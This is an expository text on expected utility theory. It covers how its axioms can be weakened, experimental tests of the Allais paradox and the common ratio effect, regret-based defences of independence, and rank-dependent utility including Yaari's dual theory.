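In the probability triangle, the horizontal axis is the chance of milk and the vertical axis is the chance of tea, so a sure coffee is at the origin. The café's lottery is the point (0.2, 0.5). Expected utility is 0.6 + 0.4 × (chance of tea) − 0.6 × (chance of milk), so each indifference curve is a line with a slope of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Replacing the coffee with its equivalent gamble moves the lottery along its indifference curve to (0.32, 0.68) on the slanted edge, where the chance of coffee is zero.

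This picture also follows directly from independence. If P and Q are equally good, mixing both with Q shows that aP + (1 − a)Q is as good as Q, so the whole segment between P and Q lies on one indifference curve, and the curves are straight. Mixing also shows why they are parallel. If we mix the sure coffee and its equivalent gamble half and half with milk, the two points move from (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). By independence, the two new lotteries are again equally good, and the segment between them has the same slope as before, 1.5.

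### What the utilities measure

The ratio 0.6/0.4 is an exchange rate between chances. Starting from a sure coffee, this person will accept two more percentage points of milk in exchange for three more points of tea. Under the axioms, utility numbers come only from such exchange rates. When the outcomes are amounts of money, the exchange rates determine the curvature of u, and a curve that flattens as money increases means risk aversion.

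The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale u need not measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. In the earlier case, $40 is halfway between nothing and $100 on a scale v of strength of preference. Suppose also that $30 is the least you would accept in exchange for an even chance of $100 or nothing. The halfway point on u is then $30. If you can have either a sure $35 or the gamble, the gamble has the higher average v, but the $35 has the higher average u. You would choose the $35, because u is constructed to match your choices.

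The two scales are the same if "how much more do you want it?" only means "what risk would you run to get it?". In that case u measures strength of preference, but only by definition. The economists who axiomatised strength of preference in the 1920s and 1930s thought the first question had a separate meaning. If it does, people's attitudes to risk may not follow from their answers to it, since someone can coherently say that $40 is halfway and that they dislike gambling.

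There is at least one more scale, for people who rank baskets of goods by a sum of separate values, one for each good. Fishburn notes that under suitable conditions their choices between baskets fix that sum, except for the choice of zero and unit, without any gambles or judgements of strength of preference. The utilities from gambles must rank the baskets in the same order as the sum, but they can be a curved function of it. The theorem therefore can't settle the dispute. Reading u as strength of preference requires an extra premise connecting the two, which the axioms do not contain. According to Fishburn, several writers have wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had picked a word other than "utility".

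### Without continuity

Someone who is allergic to milk might first make the chance of milk as small as possible, and look at the chance of tea only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a difference in the chance of milk or, if there is none, in the chance of tea. But it violates continuity, because tea is better than coffee and coffee is better than milk, yet every mixture of tea and milk is worse than coffee, even one with only a 0.001 chance of milk.

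Rankings of this kind are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. Representing this one takes two numbers, the chance of avoiding milk and then the chance of tea, both linear in probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the general theorem, which Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. With finitely many outcomes, a ranking is complete, transitive and independent exactly when it compares lists of expected utilities in order of priority. Expected utility theory is the case in which the list has one entry. In practice the lower entries rarely matter, since they affect the ranking only if the higher ones are exactly equal. Few people with an allergy rank options this way, because they would have to avoid every café that serves milk.

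*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch 2024) shows that, under the other axioms, continuity with three outcomes amounts to the person finding two different lotteries equally good. An observation can therefore bear on continuity, even though the axiom concerns mixtures with arbitrarily small chances. Independence extends the indifference along the whole line through the two points, up to the edges of the triangle, and makes the other indifference curves parallel to it. The tea drinker's judgement about coffee supplies such a pair, but the allergic person has none. With four outcomes, the person must find three lotteries equally good that do not lie on one line. The result depends on independence, since Bauch gives a ranking that violates it and has the required indifferences but is not continuous. *Expected Utility Without Assuming Continuity* (Bauch 2026) adds that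 the condition is weaker than solvability, the assumption that any lottery ranked between two others is as good as some mixture of them.

The continuity axiom is easy to misstate. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026) is the current version of a proof first published as *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), written for Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Some ten pages cover the arithmetic of mixtures, including the fact that B(t) is a mixture of B(s) and w, before the definition of a lottery. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the theorem in another proof checker, Lean, but its continuity axiom also covers the case in which Q is as good as P. If Q equals P and P is better than R, this axiom requires some mixture of P and R to be better than P, while independence makes every such mixture worse than P. Only a person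 who finds all lotteries equally good can satisfy both axioms, so the theorem as Li coded it applies only to that person. Requiring P ≻ Q ≻ R, as Jensen did, fixes this. Readers of a machine-checked proof still have to check that its axioms are the intended ones, because the program verifies only that the conclusion follows from them.

### Without completeness or transitivity

The tea drinker may be unable to name an exact chance. They may be sure that coffee is better than a 0.5 chance of tea and worse than a 0.7 chance, but have no view about the chances in between. Robert Aumann developed the first theory of such preferences in 1962, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok characterised those that a set of utility functions can represent. In Denti's statement of the rule, P is at least as good as Q exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under *every* utility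 function in the set.

Here the set contains every utility for coffee from 0.5 to 0.7. The café's lottery is worth between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the number we choose. It is better than a sure coffee because its utility is higher for every number in the range. But the person can't rank it against a 0.68 chance of tea and otherwise milk, because which one has the higher utility depends on the number. The person doesn't find the two equally good, because then raising the chance of tea to 0.69 would make the tea and milk lottery better, and the person still can't rank them.

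*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) proves that sets of utilities can represent all preferences that satisfy independence and a suitable continuity condition if the outcomes can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, even without end. If there are too many outcomes to list, as with all the amounts of money between $0 and $1, some of these preferences have no such set. Even these preferences have a value that is linear in probabilities, provided that we allow more general values than single numbers. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) reports that a transitive ranking of lotteries, complete or not, satisfies the two-way version of independence exactly when it orders them by expected value, where the values may be vectors. Independence therefore makes value linear, and completeness and continuity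 let us write that value as one number.

One can also give up transitivity. Fishburn's theory of this kind compares lotteries in pairs with a function φ(P, Q), instead of giving each lottery its own value. The function is positive when P is better than Q, negative when P is worse, and linear in the probabilities of each lottery. This allows cycles, in which P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than P.

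### Without independence

The weaker condition of betweenness requires only that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, and that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. Indifference curves are still straight under this condition, but they need not be parallel. For example, the vendor from the discussion of the missing axiom rates a lottery by adding the chance of a $50 gain to half the chance of $0, then dividing by one plus the chance of a $50 loss. All lotteries with the rating r lie on a line of slope 1 + 2r. The slope rises from 1 at the worst corner of the triangle to 3 at the best corner, so the vendor becomes more averse to risk as the prospects improve. If extended beyond the triangle, the lines all meet at the point (−1, −2).

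Fishburn proves that a slightly stronger form of betweenness, together with a mild continuity condition, yields the full theory if we also require two equally good lotteries to remain equally good when we mix each half and half with the same third lottery. Israel Herstein and John Milnor had already used this fifty-fifty condition as their whole independence axiom in 1953. Fishburn's conditions imply transitivity, so we don't have to assume it. Another way to weaken independence, which depends on how outcomes rank within a lottery, lets the indifference curves bend.

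Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, asked how much of economics would be lost without independence. Machina assumed only that value changes smoothly as the probabilities change. A smooth curve looks straight from close up, so such a person ranks small changes near any given lottery almost as if by expected utility, using what is called the local utility function at that lottery. If the vendor's loss has a utility of 0 and the gain a utility of 1, then $0 has a local utility of ½ near a sure loss, ⅔ near a sure $0, and ¾ near a sure gain.

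The vendor's local utility for $0 is never below ½, so the vendor never likes a small shift of probability from $0 in equal parts to the gain and the loss. A large shift of this kind is a series of small ones, so the vendor never likes a large one either, and is risk averse everywhere. Machina's general result has the same form. If every local utility function rises with money, the person respects stochastic dominance, and if every one flattens as money increases, the person is risk averse. Much of what economists had derived from expected utility therefore does not depend on the independence axiom.

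A local utility function, however, does not stay the same under large changes in risk, as Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions*. We therefore can't measure it with a few small gambles and then use it to predict a choice between two very different lotteries, as we could with the tea drinker's 0.6. The approach also assumes that people's preferences are smooth, which is false for anyone who puts extra value on certainty. The value such a person gives to a lottery jumps when a sure thing becomes slightly risky, so no local utility function exists at that point.

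## The Allais choices and tests of the independence axiom

A single choice between two lotteries cannot violate the independence axiom, because the axiom only limits how one choice may relate to another. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais therefore described a pair of choices. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters usually turned into $1 million and $5 million. One choice is between A and B:

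- A: $1 million for sure
- B: $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01

The other is between C and D:

- C: $1 million with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89
- D: $5 million with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90

Allais thought sensible people could well choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, and B puts that at risk. With C or D they will probably get nothing, a 10% chance looks much like an 11% chance, and D's prize is five times as large.

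### Why A and D conflict

If someone chooses A over B by expected utility, then, with the prizes in millions,

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). If the same person chooses D over C, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the earlier result. No utility function fits both choices, however risk averse the person is.

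Choosing A and D violates the independence axiom. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A gives $1 million for certain, and B gives G with probability 0.11 and $1 million otherwise. C gives $1 million with probability 0.11 and nothing otherwise, and D gives G with probability 0.11 and nothing otherwise. Under independence, someone who prefers a sure $1 million to G should choose A and C, and someone who prefers G should choose B and D. Economists call the choice of A and D the common consequence effect, because changing a consequence that both options share changes the choice.

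In the probability triangle, with the chance of winning nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of winning $5 million on the vertical, A is the origin, B is (0.01, 0.10), C is (0.89, 0) and D is (0.90, 0.10). The lines AB and CD have the same length and a slope of 10. Under expected utility the indifference lines are parallel, so a person chooses A and C if the lines are steeper than 10, and B and D if they are flatter. A person who chooses A and D has indifference curves that are steeper near the origin than near the right-hand corner. These curves fan out, like those of the ice-cream vendor with the odd ratings. A person who makes the opposite violation, choosing B and C, has curves that fan in.

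### The common ratio problem

Allais had a second example, in which every chance of winning shrinks by the same factor. A person may prefer 100 million francs for sure to a 98% chance of 500 million, but also prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this type of problem famous in 1979, in the paper that introduced prospect theory. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 80% of participants took the sure 3,000, but 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have made both of these choices.

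With u(0) = 0, choosing a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Choosing a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 implies 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), or 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Making both choices violates independence because each lottery in the second pair gives the corresponding option from the first pair with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise. In the triangle, the line joining the first pair runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8). The line joining the second pair runs from (0.75, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), with the same slope of 4 and a quarter of the length.

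Kahneman and Tversky attributed both effects to decision weights that give certainty extra importance. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) attribute them instead to an aversion to receiving nothing, and report laboratory evidence for this aversion and hardly any for a special taste for certainty. For this aversion to explain the choices, people would have to dislike an option because it contains some chance of nothing. A very low utility for nothing would not be enough, since u(0) cancels out of the inequalities.

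### Money managers and football fans

Savage's sure-thing principle allows the same kind of test without any stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers at a workshop to choose between acts whose payoffs depended on the change in the Dow Jones share index from one day's close to the next. The managers chose between f and g, and then between f′ and g′:

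| Act | Change below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| g | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| f′ | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| g′ | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

If the index changes by less than 30 points, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′. In the other two events, f pays the same as f′, and g pays the same as g′. Anyone who prefers f to g should therefore prefer f′ to g′, whatever they believe about the index. But 53% of the managers chose f and g′.

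Tversky and Kahneman found nearly the same result with 98 Stanford students, who chose between acts that depended on the score of a coming football game. The prizes were only $10 and $30, and one student in ten, picked at random, received the payoff from one of their choices. Of the students, 46% violated the principle in the same direction. So the pattern does not depend on large imaginary sums, and given the managers' result, it is probably not due to unfamiliarity with financial risk.

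### When the pattern appears and when it reverses

Other experimenters have failed to find the pattern, or have found its opposite. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments on the common consequence problem and called the effect "fragile". The standard switch (A and D) was the clearly more common violation in 38 experiments and the opposite switch (B and C) in 16, while 27 showed no clear difference. The common ratio effect has appeared more consistently. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found the standard effect in 85 of 143 designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

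The size of the prizes affects these choices. In Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller's Dutch study, 34% of a representative sample chose A and D when the prizes were imaginary millions, and 16% chose B and C. When the prizes were small and real, these shares fell to 19% and 7%, and in a student laboratory 92% of choices were consistent with expected utility. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that imaginary prizes raise the chance of the standard switch by about ten percentage points on average. The switch also becomes more likely as the middle prize gets closer to the top one.

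However, the agreement with expected utility at small stakes is weak support for independence. In Allais's problem, B has 1.39 times the expected money of A. When the prizes are dollars instead of millions of dollars, few people have a reason to turn B down, and someone who clearly prefers both B and D satisfies the axiom without much of a test. B and D is the most common pair of choices across the experiments.

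Presentation matters even more. John Conlisk gave 236 people the usual version, and 44% chose A and D while 7% chose B and C. When he described the same lotteries in stages to another 212 people, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. People seem to follow independence much more often when they can see the shared part as a separate stage. But Conlisk's participants evidently did not treat the staged lottery as equivalent to its single-stage version, so his result attributes some of the violations to the failure of that assumed equivalence rather than of independence.

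The slope of the lines in the triangle also affects the result. Allais moved 0.11 of probability from $1 million, almost all of it to $5 million. When experimenters divide the probability about equally between the best and worst prizes, fanning in tends to be more common than fanning out. In one experiment of this type, by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, 56% chose B and C and 3% chose A and D. This is evidence against theories in which indifference curves always fan out, but it does not support independence, which rules out both kinds of switch.

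### Could random error produce the effect?

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries twice. In 2005 Graham Loomes warned that this randomness could produce a common ratio effect even in people who rank lotteries by expected utility.

Suppose u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.9 and u(4,000) = 1. The sure 3,000 has a utility of 0.9 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has 0.8, a gap of 0.1. Dividing both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, also divides the gap by four, to 0.025. Suppose also that a random error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, is added to the gap in each comparison. The person takes the sure 3,000 unless the error is below −0.1, so they take it 75% of the time. They take the 25% chance of 3,000 unless the error is below −0.025, so they take it only 56% of the time. If a hundred such people answer both questions, with separate errors, about 33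 switch in Allais's direction and 14 in the opposite one, even though all hundred have the same preferences, which satisfy independence.

These errors pull the share choosing the safer option towards a half, but not past it. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, only 35% chose the 25% chance of 3,000. Errors can produce this drop below a half only if people's preferences differ. Echenique and Tserenjigmid give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the safer option both times and one-third prefer the riskier one. If the cautious people always take the sure thing but choose at random between the scaled-down lotteries, and the others never err, then two-thirds take the sure thing and only one-third take the safer scaled-down lottery.

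This explanation has a limit. If nobody errs more than half the time, and errors are at least as common with the scaled-down lotteries as with the original ones, then the share choosing the safer scaled-down lottery must be at least half the share choosing the sure thing. Kahneman and Tversky's 35% is five points below half of 80%, but in a sample of about a hundred people that shortfall could easily be chance.

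### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to name amounts. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, people would name the sure amount m that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the amount m′ for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, u(m) = 0.8u(4,000) and 0.25u(m′) = 0.2u(4,000), so m and m′ are equal. Someone with Allais's preferences gives a higher m′. If errors scatter both answers evenly around the true amount, they don't make either answer tend to be higher. With 900 online participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference between m and m′. They also gave the same people paired choices, and showed how errors could produce the common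 ratio effect in the choices of people whose valuations showed no sign of it.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that whether this method is better depends on where the randomness comes from. If a random error is added to the utility of each lottery, comparing the shares of people who choose the safer option gives a biased test, as in the example with 75% and 56%. If instead a person's utility function itself varies from moment to moment, each momentary function favours the sure 3,000 exactly when it favours the 25% chance of 3,000, so the two shares should be equal and any real difference between them is evidence against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think varying utility is the better model of a fallible expected-utility maximiser, partly because a person with added errors sometimes chooses a stochastically dominated lottery.

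Added errors can bias the valuations too. Suppose a person makes an error e in judging the 20% chance of 4,000. Then 0.25u(m′) = 0.2u(4,000) + e, so the error in u(m′) is 4e. For a risk-averse person, converting this back to money raises the average answer, because an upward error in utility adds more money than an equal downward error removes. Under this model, comparing average valuations is therefore unbiased only for risk-neutral people. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive average valuations if the errors and the degree of risk aversion can be chosen freely. Counting how often m is higher than m′ instead can also mislead when the errors in the two answers are correlated.

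These proofs weaken the case for valuations, but they don't fully explain the 2024 result. If errors are equally large in both questions, the bias raises m′ and so makes the effect easier to find. To hide a real effect in the averages, the errors in judging the 80% chance would have to be more than four times as large as those in judging the 20% chance. Another possible explanation is that people evaluate gambles differently when naming a price than when choosing. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that people's answers to the same common ratio problem differed systematically across the three tasks.

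Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend testing whether the majority choice changes, since neither added errors nor a varying utility function moves a single person's choice frequency across one half. By this standard, 41% of the 143 published designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 experiment, the figures are 10% and 10%. The choice of prizes and probabilities probably explains part of the gap. They calculated the choices of a person who follows prospect theory for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 combinations (10.5%) made this person switch, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected payoff.

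The majority standard can find a violation where there is none, because the majority choice in the mixed population described above changes even though nobody violates independence. A more lenient standard would count a result as a violation only if no such population could produce it. But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by people who followed prospect theory, the lenient standard detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 trials, and the majority standard in 9,727. The disagreement over standards is therefore largely about which errors in people's choices are plausible.

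### Repeated choices and a wider range of lotteries

A more direct approach is to identify each person's errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, gave 115 Zurich students 18 pairs of lotteries, repeated each pair 11 times, and timed every answer. One of each student's choices, picked at random, was played for small real stakes. People tend to answer quickly when they find one option much better and slowly when the two are close. The researchers therefore counted how often a student had chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If one option is ahead at every cut-off, then in a wide class of models every combination of utilities and errors that fits the data gives that option the higher utility. This condition held in almost 90% of cases, and both of Allais's effects were common among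 the preferences it revealed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that the earlier data did not rule out error, but their own data are hard to explain by error alone.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, then used valuations again, with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. They linked the two problems through a single set of lotteries. In one example of a common ratio problem, people compare $27 for sure with a 90% chance of $35, and a 10% chance of $27 with a 9% chance of $35. The set also includes a mixture of the first two options, which gives $27 with probability 0.90, $35 with probability 0.09 and nothing with probability 0.01. Replacing the 90% chance of $35 with this mixture produces a common consequence problem.

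Both of Allais's effects appeared near the classic probabilities. The common ratio effect grew as the ratio became smaller and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The common consequence effect shrank as the gamble's chance of winning fell, and then reversed strongly. Participants also liked mixtures, often valuing them above what expected utility allows. Someone who prefers a mixture to both of its parts violates even betweenness, the weaker condition that the vendor with the odd ratings satisfies. The most common combination of effects across individuals was a common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in valuations to real differences between people.

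Independence therefore describes many people's choices poorly, even after allowing for error. But the evidence does not support replacing it with a general rule that indifference curves fan out.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

A defender of independence can accept all these choices and deny that they violate the axiom. Someone who gets nothing after choosing B has given up a sure million and may regret it, whereas someone who gets nothing after choosing D would probably have got nothing from C too. If regret makes these different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the terms in the two inequalities no longer cancel. Suppose that $5 million has a utility of 1, $1 million has 0.9, and nothing, without regret, has 0. D is then worth 0.100 and C 0.099. B is worth 0.901 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing with regret, so A, at 0.9, is better than B if that utility is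 below −0.1.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, turn this reply into a theory. They treat an outcome as a record of which option the person chose and what every option would have paid. A person's preferences over lotteries on these records satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when the person ranks the lotteries by the expected value of a utility function on records. Standard expected utility is the special case in which the person does not care what the unchosen options would have paid.

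They apply the theory to Kahneman and Tversky's problem with a formula for regret that David Bell proposed in 1982. The formula adds a bonus to the money if the chosen option paid more than the other, and subtracts a penalty if it paid less. The penalty grows very steeply with the amount missed. Taking the sure 3,000 means missing at most 1,000, whereas taking the gamble brings a 20% chance of missing 3,000, so the sure thing is better. If the scaled-down lotteries depend on separate draws, someone holding the 25% ticket for 3,000 has a 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% chance of getting nothing while the other ticket pays 4,000, and someone holding the 20% ticket for 4,000 has a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of getting nothing while the other pays 3,000. With a steep enough penalty, the 15% chance of missing 4,000 matters more than the 20% chance of missing 3,000, so the person takes the ticket for 4,000, which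 produces the common ratio effect.

Independence still holds for the records, but it no longer connects the two choices. On the old description, each scaled-down ticket gave a one-quarter chance of the original option and the same three-quarters chance of nothing. The records include which ticket the person chose, so getting nothing is no longer the same outcome for both tickets.

Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, notes that independence gives expected utility most of its empirical content. But if a theorist can defend the axiom by giving "nothing" a new utility whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no pair of choices like Allais's can refute it. The same move protects transitivity. Koch and colleagues describe three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: *a* pays 2, 4 or 9, *b* pays 1, 6 or 8, and *c* pays 3, 5 or 7. With independent draws, *a* beats *b*, *b*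 beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each with probability 5/9. Someone who only wants to do better than the rejected option therefore chooses in a cycle. If the records include the rejected option, there is no cycle, because "*a*, having rejected *b*" and "*a*, having rejected *c*" are different options. One can remove the visible cycle by letting the records cover all the lotteries under discussion, including those not on offer. But then a person's preference between two lotteries may depend on a third that they cannot choose.

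The utilities are also harder to measure. The axioms determine them only if a person ranks every lottery over records, including those that would result from choosing an option with advance knowledge of what each will pay. The person must also compare situations with different odds, because choices within a single situation are compatible with many utilities. Experimenters cannot offer most of these choices. They also often state the odds of two lotteries without saying whether one draw decides both, which leaves the theorist free to choose the assumption that fits.

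The reply is testable if its defenders specify in advance what the records contain. Suppose a single draw from a hundred numbered balls decides both scaled-down tickets. Both tickets pay on balls 1 to 20, only the ticket for 3,000 pays on balls 21 to 25, and neither pays on the rest. The possible regrets are then the same as in the choice between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000, each with a quarter of its original probability. If a person doesn't care which ticket they hold when both lose, independence applied to the records rules out a switch in preference between the two choices. An experimenter can therefore test whether regret explains the common ratio effect by changing only the draw and keeping the odds the same.

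## Weighting probabilities by the rank of outcomes

Someone who defends independence by describing the outcomes more finely still weights utilities by their probabilities. One can instead leave the outcomes alone and change the weights. Just as Bernoulli replaced each amount of money x with a utility u(x), one can replace each probability p with w(p), where w is a weighting function that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. A lottery that gives x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is then worth w(p₁)u(x₁) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ). Psychologists had used formulas like this since the late 1940s, and Jagdish Handa proposed one to economists in 1977.

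### Why separate weights fail

Suppose that utility is linear in money, w(0.1) = 0.19 and w(0.2) = 0.26. A 0.2 chance of $100 then scores 0.26 × 100 = 26. Cutting the prize to $99 in half of the winning cases makes the lottery worse, but the resulting 0.1 chance of $100 and 0.1 chance of $99 score 0.19 × 100 + 0.19 × 99 = 37.81. The formula ranks the worse lottery higher because two chances of 0.1 have a combined weight of 0.38, while a single chance of 0.2 has a weight of only 0.26.

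The opposite mistake occurs when the weights of separate probabilities add up to less than the weight of their sum. If w(0.5) = 0.42, a sure $100 scores 100, but an even chance of $100 or $101 scores 0.42 × 201 = 84.42.

Avoiding both mistakes requires that w(p + q) always equal w(p) + w(q). Ten chances of 0.1 then share a total weight of 1, so w(0.1) = 0.1 and w(0.3) = 0.3. The same argument gives w(p) = p for every fraction p and, since w never falls, for every number in between. Separate weighting therefore respects stochastic dominance only if it reduces to expected utility. Wakker (1989) points out in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that the scores also jump. If the $99 prize rises towards $100, the score climbs towards 38, then drops to 26 when the two prizes become equal.

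Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, recalls that the *Journal of Political Economy* received a flood of comments pointing out Handa's error and printed only Fishburn's. Machina, then a graduate student, sent one, as did Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra working on an honours thesis. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the problem independently. In their 1979 theory, people discard dominated options before they evaluate the rest. But this produces cycles. With the weights above, a sure $30 scores 30, so a person would choose the worse lottery over the $30, the $30 over the better lottery, and the better lottery over the worse one.

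### Quiggin's solution

Looking for a way to correct Handa's formula, Quiggin imagined a worker whose wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00. The worker also has one chance in 100,000 of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Each ordinary wage, such as $20,439.72, is just as unlikely as the million, but Quiggin thought it reasonable for people to weight an extreme outcome differently from an intermediate one. Separate weighting cannot do this, because each weight depends only on the outcome's probability.

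Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, let the weight depend on rank as well. List the outcomes from best to worst. The decision weight of an outcome is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better):

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The value of the lottery is π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ). Economists now call this rank-dependent utility. In the lottery with the $100 and $99 prizes, $100 has a weight of 0.19, $99 has 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07, and winning nothing has 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. The lottery's value is 19 + 6.93 = 25.93, just below the 26 of the better one. The weights of any lottery add up to 1, because each value of w added in one weight is subtracted in the next, leaving only w(1) = 1.

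To see why the rule respects stochastic dominance in general, build up the value from the worst outcome. The person is certain to get at least xₙ, and each better level adds its extra utility, multiplied by w of the chance of reaching it:

u(xₙ) + w(chance of at least xₙ₋₁) × [u(xₙ₋₁) − u(xₙ)] + … + w(chance of at least x₁) × [u(x₁) − u(x₂)].

Collecting the terms for each outcome gives the decision weights again. A dominating lottery has at least as high a chance of reaching every level as the lottery it dominates, so none of its terms is lower, and if w is strictly increasing, at least one is higher. In the example, both lotteries have a 0.2 chance of reaching $99, which contributes 0.26 × 99 = 25.74 to each. The last dollar adds 0.26 to the better lottery and 0.19 to the worse one.

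Wakker argues that w should apply to the whole chance of getting an outcome or anything better, just as Bernoulli applied u to the whole amount of money rather than to each coin separately. Quiggin instead weighted the chance of getting an outcome or anything worse, which gives the same theory if 1 − w(1 − p) replaces w(p).

Quiggin's axioms kept independence only for fifty-fifty mixtures that combine ranked outcomes in order. They forced w(½) to equal ½, a restriction that later versions dropped. They also did not guarantee that w rises or that it stays below 1, and his proof was wrong. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) repaired the result with a minor change to the axioms. By then several people had found the formula independently, including Allais and, in social choice theory, John Weymark and Udo Ebert.

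### Yaari's dual theory

Under expected utility, a single curve, u, represents both how much an extra dollar matters to someone and how much they dislike uncertainty. Menahem Yaari's version separates the two by making utility linear in money and changing only the probabilities, so that w alone represents attitudes to risk. A lottery is then worth π₁x₁ + … + πₙxₙ, which is also its certainty equivalent.

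Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. Suppose that w(0.5) = 0.42, so a sure $42 is as good as a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. Yaari's axiom requires the two options to stay equally good when the payments of each are averaged with those of a third ticket, which pays $40 on heads. The first option then pays $41 on heads and $21 on tails, which is worth 21 + 0.42 × 20 = $29.40. The second pays $70 on heads and nothing on tails, which is worth 0.42 × 70 = $29.40. The axiom always combines the best payments of one lottery with the best of the other, which EconPort's *The Dual Theory* states using inverse distribution functions.

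According to EconPort, the dual theory has its own anomalies, which are the reverse of those of expected utility. Multiplying all payments by the same number never changes a choice, so the person above finds a sure $42 million as good as an even chance of $100 million. Bernoulli's poor man and rich man would put the same price on the lottery ticket if they had the same w. An investor who divides savings between a fixed-interest account and one risky share should put everything into one or the other, because the value changes linearly as money moves between them. The St Petersburg game is worth only 1.5 ducats if w(p) = p², but its value is still infinite if w raises small probabilities.

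In rank-dependent utility, u and w are generally both curved, so an experimenter has to separate their effects. The certainty equivalent of a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes with utilities 0 and 1 has a utility of w(0.5), not ½. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, measures utility by comparing trade-offs instead. Suppose that $100 on heads and $10 on tails is as good to someone as $130 on heads and nothing on tails. Suppose also that $130 on heads and $10 on tails is as good as $165 on heads and nothing on tails. In both cases the extra money on heads exactly makes up for losing $10 on tails, so the steps from $100 to $130 and from $130 to $165 are equal in utility, whatever the weights of heads and tails.

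### Allais's choices with ranked weights

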